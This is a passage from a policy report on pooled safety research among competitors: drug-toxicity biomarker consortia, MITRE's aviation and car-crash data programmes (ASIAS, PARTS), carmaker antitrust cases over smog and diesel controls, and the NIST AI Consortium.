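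Qualification does not prevent free-riding, because companies outside the consortium get the same benefit for nothing. Members also gain early experience with the tests, a say in which ones go forward and access to one another's patents. The sixteen largest companies evidently thought these advantages made membership worthwhile.

### From rats to people

Ten years later, in 2018, FDA qualified a kidney test for human trials, a panel of six urine markers. C-Path describes this as FDA's first qualification of a safety marker for clinical use. The consortium had submitted the evidence in July 2015 with a partnership run by the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a charity that supports the government's medical research agency. According to C-Path, the evidence included a study of healthy volunteers that the consortium helped to fund. Three of the markers, KIM-1, clusterin and cystatin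 C, came from the rat list, and the other three were new.

The panel combines the six results into one average. The FDA accepted it for phase 1 trials, the earliest tests in people, when the volunteers are healthy and there is already reason to fear kidney damage from the drug. It applies to groups of volunteers on the same dose, and a doctor cannot rely on it to decide whether a particular volunteer should stop taking the drug.

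Pfizer used the panel on a drug that had injured rats' kidneys. *Qualified kidney injury biomarkers demonstrate value during early clinical drug development* reports that, in a trial with 12 healthy volunteers, the combined measure was about 30 per cent higher in people who took 100 milligrams than in those who took a placebo. That is a useful warning, although the group was very small. In January, C-Path (2026) announced a further paper on how the panel has affected drug development. That paper is not an independent assessment, because the consortium's executive director co-wrote it.

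A panel for wider use is still in development. The partners submitted a plan for it in September 2022, and FDA did not accept the plan until December 2024. In its *Qualification Plan Determination Letter* (2024), FDA asked for more evidence that the laboratory measurements were good enough for decisions about individual people.

The consortium's latest success is a marker of liver damage called glutamate dehydrogenase (GLDH). Doctors usually look for liver damage by measuring an enzyme called ALT, but muscles release ALT too, so the test can be misleading when a patient has a muscle disease. GLDH comes mainly from the liver. In November 2025 the FDA qualified it for use alongside ALT and other standard tests in clinical trials, particularly for people with muscle injury. Jiri Aubrecht, a lead researcher on the project, said the qualification had taken more than ten years from the first study.

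Tests for damage to muscles, blood vessels and the pancreas have received only letters of support, in which regulators encourage further study without accepting the test. Progress has been slow, but a test for organ damage is still useful when regulators finally decide on it.

### eTOX and eTRANSAFE

European companies have shared more sensitive data, the results of past animal studies on their own drugs. The eTOX project began collecting these results in 2010 so that researchers could build computer models to predict whether a new drug would be toxic. *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology* lists Novartis, AstraZeneca and Boehringer Ingelheim among the participants, along with universities and small software firms.

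The companies contributed data from several thousand studies in which animals received repeated doses. Until then, only the company that owned a record could see it, according to *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction*. Many of the records were written reports, so staff had to extract the findings and put them into a form a computer could read.

A trusted third party, Lhasa Limited, held the database. Lhasa is a British charity that already had long experience with confidential chemical data, and its role resembled the one that the non-profit MITRE plays for airlines' safety records. *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* describes how access depended on the sensitivity of the data:

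| Grade | Who could see the data |
|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, including people outside the project |
| Non-confidential | All participants in the project |
| Confidential | Only the company that owned the data and Lhasa |

A researcher who wanted to build a model from confidential records had to sign a secrecy agreement with the company that owned them. Contracts, software controls and physical security helped enforce the grading. A company could therefore contribute a record without showing it to a competitor. This is a weaker kind of sharing, but it probably brought in data that the companies would otherwise have withheld.

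The public money came through the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the European drug industry's trade federation. EU money went to universities, small companies and other public or non-profit partners. The large drug companies received none of it and had to match it, mainly with staff time and other in-kind contributions. The EU committed up to €1 billion to the initiative's first phase, and the companies together had to contribute at least as much.

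The rule made it hard for a large company to treat a project as a subsidy, and it gave academic partners the cash they needed to take part. But matching is a poor guide to the value of what a company shared, even though it shows how much effort the company put in, because an hour spent preparing an uninformative record costs as much as one spent on a record that reveals an unexpected danger.

The successor project, eTRANSAFE, built on this arrangement and tried to improve predictions from one species to another. Sarntivijai, Blomberg and colleagues (2022), in *eTRANSAFE*, credit eTOX with showing that 30 public and private organisations could share old toxicity data. An outside assessment, *Unlocking the potential of in silico chemical safety assessment*, also judged eTOX a success, but noted that companies had been nervous about releasing such data and that access came at a cost.

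### What the companies kept back

Each eTOX company judged how sensitive its own records were and decided on that basis whether to contribute them. Some required internal approval for every report, even when they had already shared the drug's chemical structure. Lhasa could protect the records it received, but it had no way of knowing what a company had left in its archive.

A model built on such data could have errors that are hard to detect. If companies tend to hold back their newest compounds, the model will be trained mostly on older ones and may perform worse on the drugs that developers most want to test. If they hold back embarrassing failures, it may underestimate some dangers. Neither project required participants to prove that the data they contributed were representative.

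PSTC largely avoided this problem because its members were sharing tests. A company can check whether KIM-1 detects kidney damage by using cisplatin, an old cancer drug whose effects on the kidney are well known, so it does not have to reveal what it plans to sell. Members have sometimes used their own experimental drugs as well, which C-Path's summary of its pancreas work lists only as "proprietary drug candidates". Regulators asked for more detail, and in the kidney case FDA's reviewers obtained results for each animal, which the companies had left out of their first submission.

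### Can a regulator judge evidence it helped to produce?

In the kidney case, FDA gave advice, and its scientists also ran four of the studies. Their KIM-1 results went into the submission that the agency then reviewed. In 2010, members of the review teams published an account of the process with the company scientists whose evidence they had judged. People who work together this closely may find it awkward to reject each other's work, even if everyone acts in good faith.

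The record of the review is reassuring. The FDA scientists who helped prepare the submission were not on the team that assessed it. That team rejected the companies' preferred analysis, insisted on a second reading of the slides and published a long list of faults in the studies. The European agency examined the same evidence, but in joint meetings with the FDA, so its review was not a fully separate check.

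The reviewers' final decision was more lenient than their criticism. They accepted albumin although the second reading had cast doubt on its advantage, and they accepted six markers that were each supported by only one company's measurements. This was defensible for a voluntary addition to existing tests, but the same evidence would have been too weak to justify letting companies stop examining kidney tissue.

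FDA must now accept a consortium's plan before the consortium submits its full evidence, so the agency helps decide what the studies measure and later judges the results. Agreeing the rules in advance makes it harder for companies to choose whichever analysis makes their test look best, as they could have done in 2007. But an agency that has approved a plan and watched companies spend years carrying it out may be reluctant to reject the result. Reviewers who had no part in approving the plan could more easily do so. HEI similarly has one committee supervise a study and another assess it.

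## Flight and vehicle safety data pooled through MITRE

The MITRE Corporation is an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. Rival airlines and rival carmakers give it confidential safety records that they would not show one another, and it returns combined results. Lhasa has a similar role with drug companies' animal studies, but at MITRE the firms' regulator also helps decide how to use the records. The airlines' programme is Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), and the carmakers' is the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). Both programmes have all four features of the fullest form of joint research.

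### Learning from flights that land safely

Two American airline crashes in 1996, ValuJet 592 in May and TWA 800 in July, killed 340 people. *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007) recounts that a White House commission responded in February 1997 with a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent within ten years. To meet that goal, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, joined with the industry in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). The team works out what caused past accidents and which changes might have prevented them, and airlines then adopt those changes voluntarily.

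That method yields lessons only after a crash. In October 2007, the FAA and the industry started ASIAS to look for warning signs in ordinary flights. Seven airlines signed the first agreements, according to ASIAS, and more than 220 operators have now signed, including some that fly helicopters and private aircraft. Business Aviation Insider reports that the FAA pays for the programme.

Airlines contribute two main kinds of confidential record: measurements that an aircraft's recorders make during every flight, and written reports in which pilots and other staff describe safety violations, including their own, without facing legal or disciplinary action. By January 2013, ASIAS had access to more than 136,000 staff reports and data from over 9 million flights, according to *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office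 of Inspector General. MITRE combines these with government records of weather and air traffic so that analysts can see what was happening around an aircraft when something went wrong.

Each airline removes the names of the crew and the company before sending any records. It also signs an agreement with MITRE on how MITRE may store, use and share them. The Flight Safety Foundation described an early design of the programme in which the data sat on separate private servers and analysts ran queries across them. An executive board with members from FAA, NASA, the airlines, aircraft manufacturers and labour organisations must approve every analysis. The board sends the findings to CAST, which decides whether anyone should act on them.

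An airline can compare its own results with the average for similar airlines, but it can't see a named competitor's results. MITRE must therefore be able to tell which records belong to which airline. Anonymity protects airlines from each other and from the FAA, but they still have to trust MITRE. MITRE is easier to trust because it doesn't fly or build aircraft and would gain nothing from their secrets.

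One early study looked at cockpit alarms that warn of high ground. Crews had reported a growing number of false or over-cautious alarms in Northern California, and a pilot who has learned to expect false alarms may be slow to respond to a real one. Analysts used the findings to locate other places in the country with frequent alarms, whereas a single airline might have dismissed the problem as a local nuisance. CAST adopted three safety measures as a result of the study.

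### Keeping the records away from inspectors

Pilots and airlines have little reason to report mistakes if they expect to be punished for them, so the FAA does not let its inspectors use ASIAS's confidential data to police airlines. In 2013, only about 70 FAA accounts had access to any of this data. Inspectors could join studies that concerned the airlines they supervised, but only under strict non-disclosure rules. Some airlines also chose to share their own records with inspectors.

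The auditors thought FAA had restricted access too tightly, because most inspectors did not receive even anonymous national trends. Of 292 inspectors and analysts who knew about ASIAS, 216 said such trends would improve their oversight. For example, if pooled data showed a recurring problem with one type of aircraft, an inspector could look for it at any airline that flew that type. After a Colgan Air flight crashed in New York State in 2009, accident investigators noted that the airline might have benefited from other carriers' information about the same model.

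FAA had promised to give inspectors these trends by December 2010 and later moved the date to December 2015. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that FAA still wasn't doing so. The auditors had the stronger argument, since a national trend seldom identifies a particular airline unless it concerns an aircraft type that only one or two companies fly. But FAA cannot require airlines to share these data, so it has reason to be cautious about anything that might make them stop.

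### How much safer flying became

According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, the fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83 per cent from 1998 to 2008. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) counts this risk in "full planeload equivalents". A crash that kills everyone on board counts as one, and a crash that kills a quarter of them counts as a quarter. The 65 accidents in CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) add up to 13.9 full planeload equivalents.

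The 83 per cent figure is less precise than it looks. GAO recorded that the government's original goal concerned fatal accidents per million flight hours, a different measure. ASIAS's history also applies the 83 per cent to the fatal accident rate, and says CAST had already reported it in autumn 2007.

ASIAS contributed almost nothing to that fall, because it began only as CAST was announcing the result. Some airlines had been collecting flight data and staff reports on their own, but CAST's early work relied mainly on accident investigations. The FAA credits CAST together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Oster, Strong and Zorn likewise attribute safer flying to many sources, including better aircraft and avionics.

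Flying also became safer in the rest of the world. The Flight Safety Foundation reported on a study that put a passenger's risk of death worldwide at one in 1.3 million for 1988 to 1997 and one in 2.7 million for the following decade. The American improvement appears steeper, although the two measures are not strictly comparable. CAST probably helped, but the figures do not show by how much.

ASIAS's own contribution is clearer in specific changes. Five of the 76 safety measures that CAST identified between 2007 and the 2013 audit came from confidential ASIAS data. In 2014 CAST adopted its first measures based entirely on pooled data, with no accident or incident to prompt them. In 2022 ASIAS's analysis led to a new approach path for one of Denver's runways, concluding a decade of work to reduce collision risk there.

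Such changes may well have prevented deaths, but crashes had become too rare for the statistics to show it. The federal performance report *Increase Aviation Safety* (2021) gives a rate of 0.1 deaths per 100 million people on board American carriers in the 2018 financial year, against a target of no more than 6.2. A single accident can outweigh years of such low figures, as happened in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

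Predicting accidents has also proved harder than FAA hoped. In 2013 it planned to develop ASIAS's predictive abilities through 2018, but by 2021 it did not expect to have them fully in place until 2025. ASIAS did study the Boeing 737 MAX for cases where the tail controls moved without the pilot's command, but it dates that study to 2019, the year after the first of the model's two fatal crashes.

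### PARTS: matching cars to crashes

In 2017 a group of carmakers began exploring with MITRE and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, whether the airline model would work for cars. Six carmakers took part when the partnership, PARTS, began in 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS)* (2020). PARTS now has 11 carmakers: Ford, General Motors, Honda, Hyundai, Kia, Mazda, Mitsubishi, Nissan, Stellantis, Subaru and Toyota. These companies, which do not include Tesla, sell about 80 per cent of new passenger vehicles in the United States.

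The Department of Transportation pays the whole cost, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, and carmakers contribute data and staff time. Because carmakers don't share the bill, none can save money by staying out and letting others pay. But the programme depends on one funder, and HEI's recent experience shows how quickly a federal agency can reduce its support.

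NHTSA has one vote on the governing board, the same as each carmaker, and the board acts only when everyone agrees. This reassures companies that their regulator cannot direct the research against them. It also means that any company can block a study that might embarrass it.

To find out whether a safety feature works, researchers need to know which cars have it and which cars crash. Carmakers know which features they fitted to each car, and police record crashes. Both sets of records include the car's 17-character vehicle identification number, so MITRE can match a police report to the carmaker's record of the same car.

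For each vehicle, the carmaker supplies a list of driver assistance features, the build date, the date of sale and whether the buyer was a fleet operator. NHTSA supplies police reports from 15 states, and the University of Michigan provides Michigan's reports with the state police's permission. Companies define similar features differently and states record crashes differently, so MITRE translates the data into common terms. For instance, it describes the point of impact as a position on a clock face with 12 o'clock at the front of the car. The dataset now covers 98 million vehicles from the 2015 to 2023 model years and 21.2 million crashes, and MITRE has matched 7.7 million vehicles to crashes.

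Under this arrangement, a carmaker can't easily make its products look safer than they are. It supplies the equipment lists but not the crash data, so it can't leave out the worst accidents. An airline has more control over what it sends to ASIAS, because the flight data and staff reports come from inside the company.

PARTS's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025) explains who sees what:

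| Recipient | Combined results | Comparison of a carmaker's own vehicles with the average | Another partner's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each carmaker | Yes | Yes, for its own vehicles only | No |
| NHTSA and its parent department | Yes | No | No |
| MITRE | Yes | Yes, for every participating carmaker | Yes |

PARTS also requires each class of vehicle in its studies to include models from at least three carmakers. With only two, each could work out its rival's figures by subtracting its own from the total.

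### What PARTS found about automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a car is about to hit something in front of it. Its benefit is hard to measure because police reports don't include the crashes it prevents. Researchers also can't simply compare the number of crashes among cars with and without the system, because some cars spend much more time on the road than others.

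PARTS addresses this by using crashes in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. Automatic braking should make little difference to how often that happens, so these crashes serve as a rough measure of how much people drive the car. In the newest study, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), cars without automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about 86 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For cars with automatic braking, the figure was about 37, or 57 per cent lower.

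That raw difference exaggerates the benefit, because newer cars are more likely to have the system and also tend to crash less for other reasons. PARTS adjusted for the model year and for differences in drivers, roads and weather in PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), which contains its latest estimates of how many crashes these systems prevent:

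| Crashes studied | Vehicles with the system | Vehicles without it | Estimated reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead: all crashes | 115,223 | 467,498 | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) |
| Running into the vehicle ahead: moderate or worse injury | 8,375 | 37,663 | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) |
| Running into the vehicle ahead: serious or fatal injury | 1,064 | 4,680 | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
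| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar: any injury | 4,173 | 13,047 | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) |

The last row covers a version of the system that also detects pedestrians and cyclists. It helps much less, and the estimate is less certain because there were fewer crashes to study. For ordinary automatic braking, the benefit was smaller in the most serious crashes, possibly because they more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers. The systems have improved, with the reduction rising from 45.5 per cent in 2015 to 2017 models to 51.6 per cent in 2021 to 2023 models.

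In the 2026 study, PARTS asked where cars with automatic braking still crash. It examined 495,253 vehicles that had run into the one ahead. Of those that crashed on dry roads, 20.6 per cent had the system, compared with 30.5 per cent on ice or frost. This suggests that the braking is less effective on ice. PARTS did not rule out the alternative explanation that cars in cold states are more likely to have the system, but among cars that another vehicle had hit from behind, the share with it was slightly lower on ice than on dry roads.

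Cars with the system also appeared unusually often in crashes on curved roads and in crashes involving older drivers. Older people are more likely to own a car with automatic braking, but that does not seem to fully explain the pattern among older drivers. In January, PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) had estimated a 35.3 per cent reduction for drivers aged 75 and over, compared with 52.3 per cent for those under 25.

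All these estimates have important limitations. The factory records show whether a car had the system when it was built, but not whether the driver had switched it off. Police officers, rather than doctors, judged how badly people were hurt, and there were too few deaths for a reliable separate estimate. The method also assumes that the number of times a car is hit from behind reflects how much people drive it. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment* tested this assumption with actual mileage for two vehicle classes, and the results supported the method.

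The studies give strong evidence that automatic braking prevents crashes, and a regulator can use the average result to judge whether the technology is worth having. A car buyer cannot use it to find out which company's brakes work best, because it combines systems that differ in design and quality.

### Why companies hand over their records

A single company may have too few records to recognise a rare danger. NBAA's *Safety Data Sharing* points out that many aircraft operators do not generate enough data to understand their own risks. Pooling helps only if the records are comparable, and making them comparable takes a lot of work. Airlines describe similar events in different ways, so MITRE uses software to sort reports from airline staff into common categories and extract the location of each event from the text.

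PARTS members also receive a private comparison of their own cars with the average. Tesla, as an outsider, can read the published studies for free but does not get this comparison. This reduces the temptation to free-ride without keeping the main safety findings secret. In 2013, the main intended use of the airline programme's online system was also to let members compare their own performance with the average.

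Private comparisons let a company find a weakness without giving its rivals material for their advertising. They also put less pressure on the company to improve, because a carmaker with poor results can ignore them without its customers finding out.

### What confidentiality costs

PARTS publishes its methods and many of its counts, but not the matched records of individual cars, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis from the start the way Krewski's team did with the Six Cities study. The reviewers named in the 2026 report came from MITRE and the University of Michigan, both of which work on the programme. This doesn't make the results wrong, but they would be more convincing if a team with no part in PARTS had checked them.

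MITRE cannot always get complete records. In 2013 one airline was capturing only 60 to 75 per cent of its monthly flight data because it lacked maintenance staff to download the rest. MITRE could detect such problems but could only ask the airline to fix them. At the time, ASIAS's members accounted for 95 per cent of American airline operations, but ASIAS had detailed flight data for only about 41 per cent. Staff reports have gaps too, because people choose what to report.

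OpenAI has compared AI safety work to aviation. Crash investigations can reveal what an airline's own reports left out, but a dangerous failure inside an AI company may leave no outside record.

Carmakers can leave PARTS whenever they like. Nissan and Kia are members, but neither supplied vehicle data for the 2026 study. If a company left, PARTS could lose more than that company's data, because the three-company rule might then prevent it from including a whole class of vehicle. PARTS has already used broader groups of model years in its studies of pedestrian braking and lane-keeping, partly to protect companies' identities, and this made changes over time harder to see.

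The regulators also accept limits on what they can see. NHTSA helps direct the work and its parent department pays for it, but neither can see which carmaker's automatic brakes perform worst. NHTSA can still use its ordinary powers to investigate a dangerous car, and it already holds the crash reports it gives to MITRE. To compare carmakers' brakes itself, it would have to obtain the equipment records another way.

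## The smog and diesel cases: joint research by carmakers that competition authorities challenged

In the programmes described so far, rivals pooled money, tests or records, and each company remained free to make its product as safe as it liked. Competition authorities in the United States and Europe have accused carmakers of using technical cooperation to give up that freedom. The US Justice Department sued over smog controls in 1969 but settled without a trial, so it never proved its main charge. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW over an agreement about diesel exhaust, and the companies acknowledged taking part.

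### The 1955 agreement on smog controls

In the early 1950s it became clear that cars were a major cause of smog, and the public pressed carmakers to act. On 1 July 1955 the American companies signed an agreement to share patents on pollution controls and exchange technical data through a committee of their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. The federal government encouraged carmakers to work together on pollution controls, according to TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*.

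Most of this was ordinary pre-competitive research, but the companies also gave each other a veto, so the slowest company could hold back the others. No company could release information about a new device, or announce that it would use one, until all the others agreed, as a judge explained in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1973).

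An appendix to the same court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) lists what the committee's panels discussed in the late 1960s. Many of the reports concern how to measure exhaust, a natural subject for joint work. But on 17 December 1968, American Motors, Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and International Harvester each gave one panel a short paper on the pollution controls for their 1970 models. Such plans are competitively sensitive information, meaning facts that would help rivals coordinate, such as prices, release dates or product plans. A company that knows which controls its rivals will install next year has less reason to install better ones.

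### What the government alleged

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four largest American carmakers: General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in researching, developing, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents from outsiders, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970).

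The main example was a device that returned unburned gasoline to the engine from its lower part, the crankcase. It cost the buyer $5 to $10. The government said the companies could have fitted it a year before they did, on their 1963 models, but had agreed to wait. It also said executives had lied when they called it "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and had changed course only because outside companies had developed similar devices. The carmakers denied wrongdoing. Chrysler warned that the charges would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government said it wanted.

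Carmakers might have delayed pollution controls even without an agreement. The buyer pays for the device but everyone breathes the cleaner air, so a company could expect few extra sales from fitting one early. An agreement would still have helped them delay, because once one company fits a device, the others can no longer tell regulators that it is impossible.

### A settlement without a finding

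Before the suit, a grand jury investigated the companies for eighteen months and gathered a great deal of evidence, but it returned no indictment. According to Nader, in *Smelly Business*, the Johnson administration decided against criminal charges.

The two sides then negotiated a settlement over eight months. Several states, cities and private claimants tried to block it or add an admission of liability. An admission would have helped them sue for triple damages. The companies refused to settle on those terms, and in October 1969 the court approved the settlement without an admission. The evidence stayed with the Justice Department, where claimants could seek it by subpoena if they showed good cause.

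The settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls or presenting a united front to regulators, according to a summary published with the court's decision in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981). The settlement still bound the carmakers when they helped launch HEI in 1980, but HEI needed none of their technology.

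Later lawsuits did not prove the charge either. In 34 suits, most of them brought by states, the plaintiffs wanted carmakers to install controls at their own expense on cars they had already sold. They alleged that the companies had held back crankcase controls nationally from the 1960 to the 1963 model year, a longer delay than the government had alleged, but conceded that their case did not depend on proving any specific delay. In 1973 the judge assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay, and dismissed the suits anyway. The judge ruled that antitrust law could be used to restore competition but not to make companies clean the air. An appeals court also ruled against the plaintiffs in 1976, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

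The judge wrote that the patent-sharing agreement was not illegal in itself, but called the results of the cooperation "less than spectacular". The companies' veto over one another's announcements is well documented, but their use of it to hold back a device that was ready remains an allegation.

### How the settlement was relaxed

In August 1981 the Justice Department and the carmakers agreed to loosen the restrictions. The court set their agreement aside that November because the department had not published the required explanation or invited public comment. A revised settlement took effect in November 1982 and lasted five years.

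The new terms expressly allowed joint research on pollution controls and let companies submit joint statements to regulators. Companies still could not agree to delay a device, restrict when another company could install one, or stop a member from giving a regulator its own view. They had to send the Justice Department any agreement to share future patents or limit publicity about research, and the department could still sue over an agreement even if it had not responded when it received it. Carmakers also had to license their older shared patents, generally free of charge, to anyone who asked.

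These terms are a better model for joint safety research than the 1969 ones. A ban on agreed delay targets the conduct the government had complained about, while a ban on sharing confidential technology stops useful work as well as harmful work.

### The diesel agreement

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air. Many diesel cars reduce these emissions with selective catalytic reduction, which injects a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more fluid can remove more of the pollution, but the driver must then refill the tank more often or the carmaker must fit a larger one, which adds weight and takes up space.

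On 25 June 2009, Daimler, Volkswagen and BMW agreed to use small tanks that would last 10,000 kilometres. The companies assumed that a car would use 0.8 to 1.0 litres of fluid per 1,000 kilometres, as the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish version of its official summary, explains. The tank size follows from multiplying the two figures:

10 × 0.8 to 1.0 litres = 8 to 10 litres

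If a company used 1.5 litres of fluid per 1,000 kilometres to clean the exhaust more thoroughly, a 10-litre tank would run dry after about 6,700 kilometres. A company that kept to both the tank size and the refill distance could not use much more fluid than its rivals, so an agreement on tank size could limit how clean the cars were.

The companies knew that more fluid would allow some models to clean their exhaust better than the law required in some real driving conditions, but they signalled to each other that they would not aim to do so. They also exchanged tank sizes, refill distances and expected fluid use for different models. The conduct ended on 1 October 2014, when they confirmed at a meeting that they could not agree on a uniform tank.

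The Commission's fines totalled €875,189,000. Volkswagen, including its Audi and Porsche brands, had to pay about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the conduct in December 2015. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* puts the fine it avoided at about €727 million.

To set the fines, the Commission took 16 per cent of each company's 2013 sales of new diesel cars with these systems and multiplied it by 5.27, the number of years the conduct lasted. It then added another 16 per cent of those sales as a deterrent. Before discounts, the total for each company was almost exactly one year's sales of those cars. Each company received 20 per cent off because the type of case was new and 10 per cent off for settling, and Volkswagen received a further 45 per cent off for cooperating.

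### Why it was illegal without a price agreement

Companies compete on quality as well as price. The law limited nitrogen oxide emissions, but a carmaker could still compete for buyers with a cleaner car or one that needed fewer refills. The companies agreed not to reduce emissions further than the law required. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said that they had denied customers the chance to buy less polluting cars, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021).

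European competition law, the equivalent of American antitrust law, explicitly forbids agreements that limit technical development. Wolters Kluwer notes that the Commission had never before fined companies on that ground alone. The Commission classed the agreement as a restriction "by object", meaning one so harmful by nature that an authority need not prove it had any effect.

That rule mattered here because the carmakers never adopted a uniform tank, and the tanks they fitted were much larger than the ones they had discussed. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW's spokesman, Rebstock, argued that the talks had not influenced the company's products and were meant to help create a network for refilling the fluid. BMW had fitted two tanks in most of its vehicles, and the carmakers had told the oil industry and trade associations what they were trying to do.

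BMW has a point, because the Commission did not have to show that anyone bought a dirtier car as a result. But rivals who have told each other that they won't exceed a standard can hold back with less fear of being outdone, even if they never agree on a tank size. A rule that applied only to agreements that worked would also be hard to enforce, because an authority would have to show how clean the cars would otherwise have been.

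The Commission narrowed its case, dropping for lack of evidence a charge that the companies had also delayed particle filters for petrol cars. BMW said the Commission had also dropped an allegation that the companies jointly developed software to restrict the fluid, and had found no sign of collusion over cheating on emissions tests. Daily Sabah (2021) reported that the case was separate from the scandal over Volkswagen's cheating software.

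### What the Commission left alone

On the day of the fines, the European Commission's competition department sent the companies a letter (*Case AT.40178*, 2021) about eight other kinds of cooperation that it saw no reason to investigate further. The letter is not a formal decision, but other companies can use its reasoning.

| Joint work | Main reason for leaving it alone |
|---|---|
| Software platform for controlling the fluid | Each company configured it separately for its own models |
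| Concentrating joint development on liquid systems | Each company could still develop and sell other technologies |
| Standard opening for filling the tank | Drivers could use any bottle or pump |
| Specifications for parts | They set minimum quality, and each company could ask for more |
| Quality standards for the fluid | Suppliers could sell one product for all the cars |
| Warnings to refill | Buyers were unlikely to choose a car for its warnings, and a common system could help those who switched cars |
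| Planning a supply network | The cars needed one, and the companies could share demand data only in anonymous, combined form |
| Common position on future laws | It was limited to influencing legislation and could not be used to coordinate conduct in the market |

### Signs that research has become a restriction

The most reliable warning sign is an agreement to limit performance. The carmakers could agree on a minimum quality for parts because a company that wanted better parts could still order them. AI companies could likewise agree on a minimum set of safety evaluations, as long as each remained free to run more. If they promised to run no others, that would resemble the carmakers' promise not to clean exhaust more than the law required.

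Rivals can finish a study together, but each should decide for itself when to use the results, as the 1982 settlement required. An agreement to delay a product because it may be dangerous is harder to judge. Whether antitrust law should permit such agreements is part of the 2026 dispute over AI safety work.

A ban on independent work is also a bad sign. The Commission's officials relied on each company's freedom to pursue alternatives when they accepted the joint focus on liquid systems. The 1955 agreement did not entirely prevent independent work, since Chrysler insisted on modifying engines while others favoured add-on devices. But a company has less reason to invest in its own solution if its rivals can stop it from announcing the result.

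Secrecy is harder to interpret, because airlines and drug companies keep records confidential for good reasons, while the diesel talks were illegal even though, by BMW's account, the carmakers were open about them. It is more worrying when companies hide from a regulator what they can do, as the US government alleged carmakers had done over the 1966 models. The form of the data also matters. PARTS gives carmakers only combined figures, whereas the diesel companies told one another about their own models.

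### Would a regulator in the room have helped?

In the smog case, officials already had some contact with the joint work. The panels' papers include a proposal to compare the carmakers' exhaust measurements with those of the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, which set national emission standards at the time. But this contact did not show officials everything the companies had developed. A regulator with its own engineers, a seat on the committee and access to the committee's data could have challenged a false claim that a device was impossible, and would probably have made the alleged delay much harder.

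An emissions regulator might not have objected to the diesel agreement. The companies intended their cars to meet the legal limit, and smaller tanks had benefits such as lower weight and fuel use. Officials enforcing the limit could easily have treated tank size as an engineering detail. Their presence might even have made the companies feel safer about the agreement.

A competition official would have been more likely to see the problem. A joint programme could send its founding terms to the competition authority before work begins, and report any later agreement about product features or dates. These disclosures would still not reveal an informal understanding reached at a technical meeting. The Commission learned of the diesel agreement because Daimler, which stood to avoid a large fine, reported it more than a year after the conduct had ended.

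## The US government's AI consortium at NIST

The US government set up its own joint AI programme and decides who may join, whereas carmakers ran the smog and diesel talks themselves. NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, launched the programme in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and renamed it the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026. Most of the leading American developers were founding members, and public money pays for NIST's part of the work. But NIST is not a regulator, and it has published few results from the consortium.

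NIST (2023) opened the consortium to any organisation that could contribute expertise, products, data or models. More than 600 applied within 75 days, and NIST began with more than 200 of them. NIST's list of founding members includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, but not xAI. METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous behaviour, are also on the list, as are universities, banks, the New York Public Library and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids.

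### What each member signs

Every member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST. Congress created this kind of contract in the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 so that government laboratories could work with private companies. The laboratory may supply staff, equipment and facilities and may accept money from its partners, but the law forbids it from giving them money.

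NIST expects only in-kind contributions from consortium members: technical expertise, models or data, computing infrastructure, and space for workshops. An applicant describes what it plans to contribute, and NIST doesn't promise to use it. A developer can therefore join without offering its newest model or its most worrying test results.

Under the 1986 law, a company normally owns any invention its employees make on their own during the joint work, and the government receives a free licence to use it for public purposes. If a government scientist helped make the invention, the laboratory must offer its partner a licence or, if there are several partners, offer them rights that together amount to an exclusive licence. The law gives other members no automatic right to use a company's own invention, whereas drug companies in the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium had to give one another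 access to their patents.

The law also forbids NIST from disclosing trade secrets it obtains from a partner. If the joint research produces such information, the agency can withhold it for up to five years, even from freedom of information requests. These protections don't help a company that describes a weakness in its model at a working-group meeting, because its competitors hear it too. They also don't cover applications, and NIST warns applicants to leave confidential information out of them.

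### What the working groups produced

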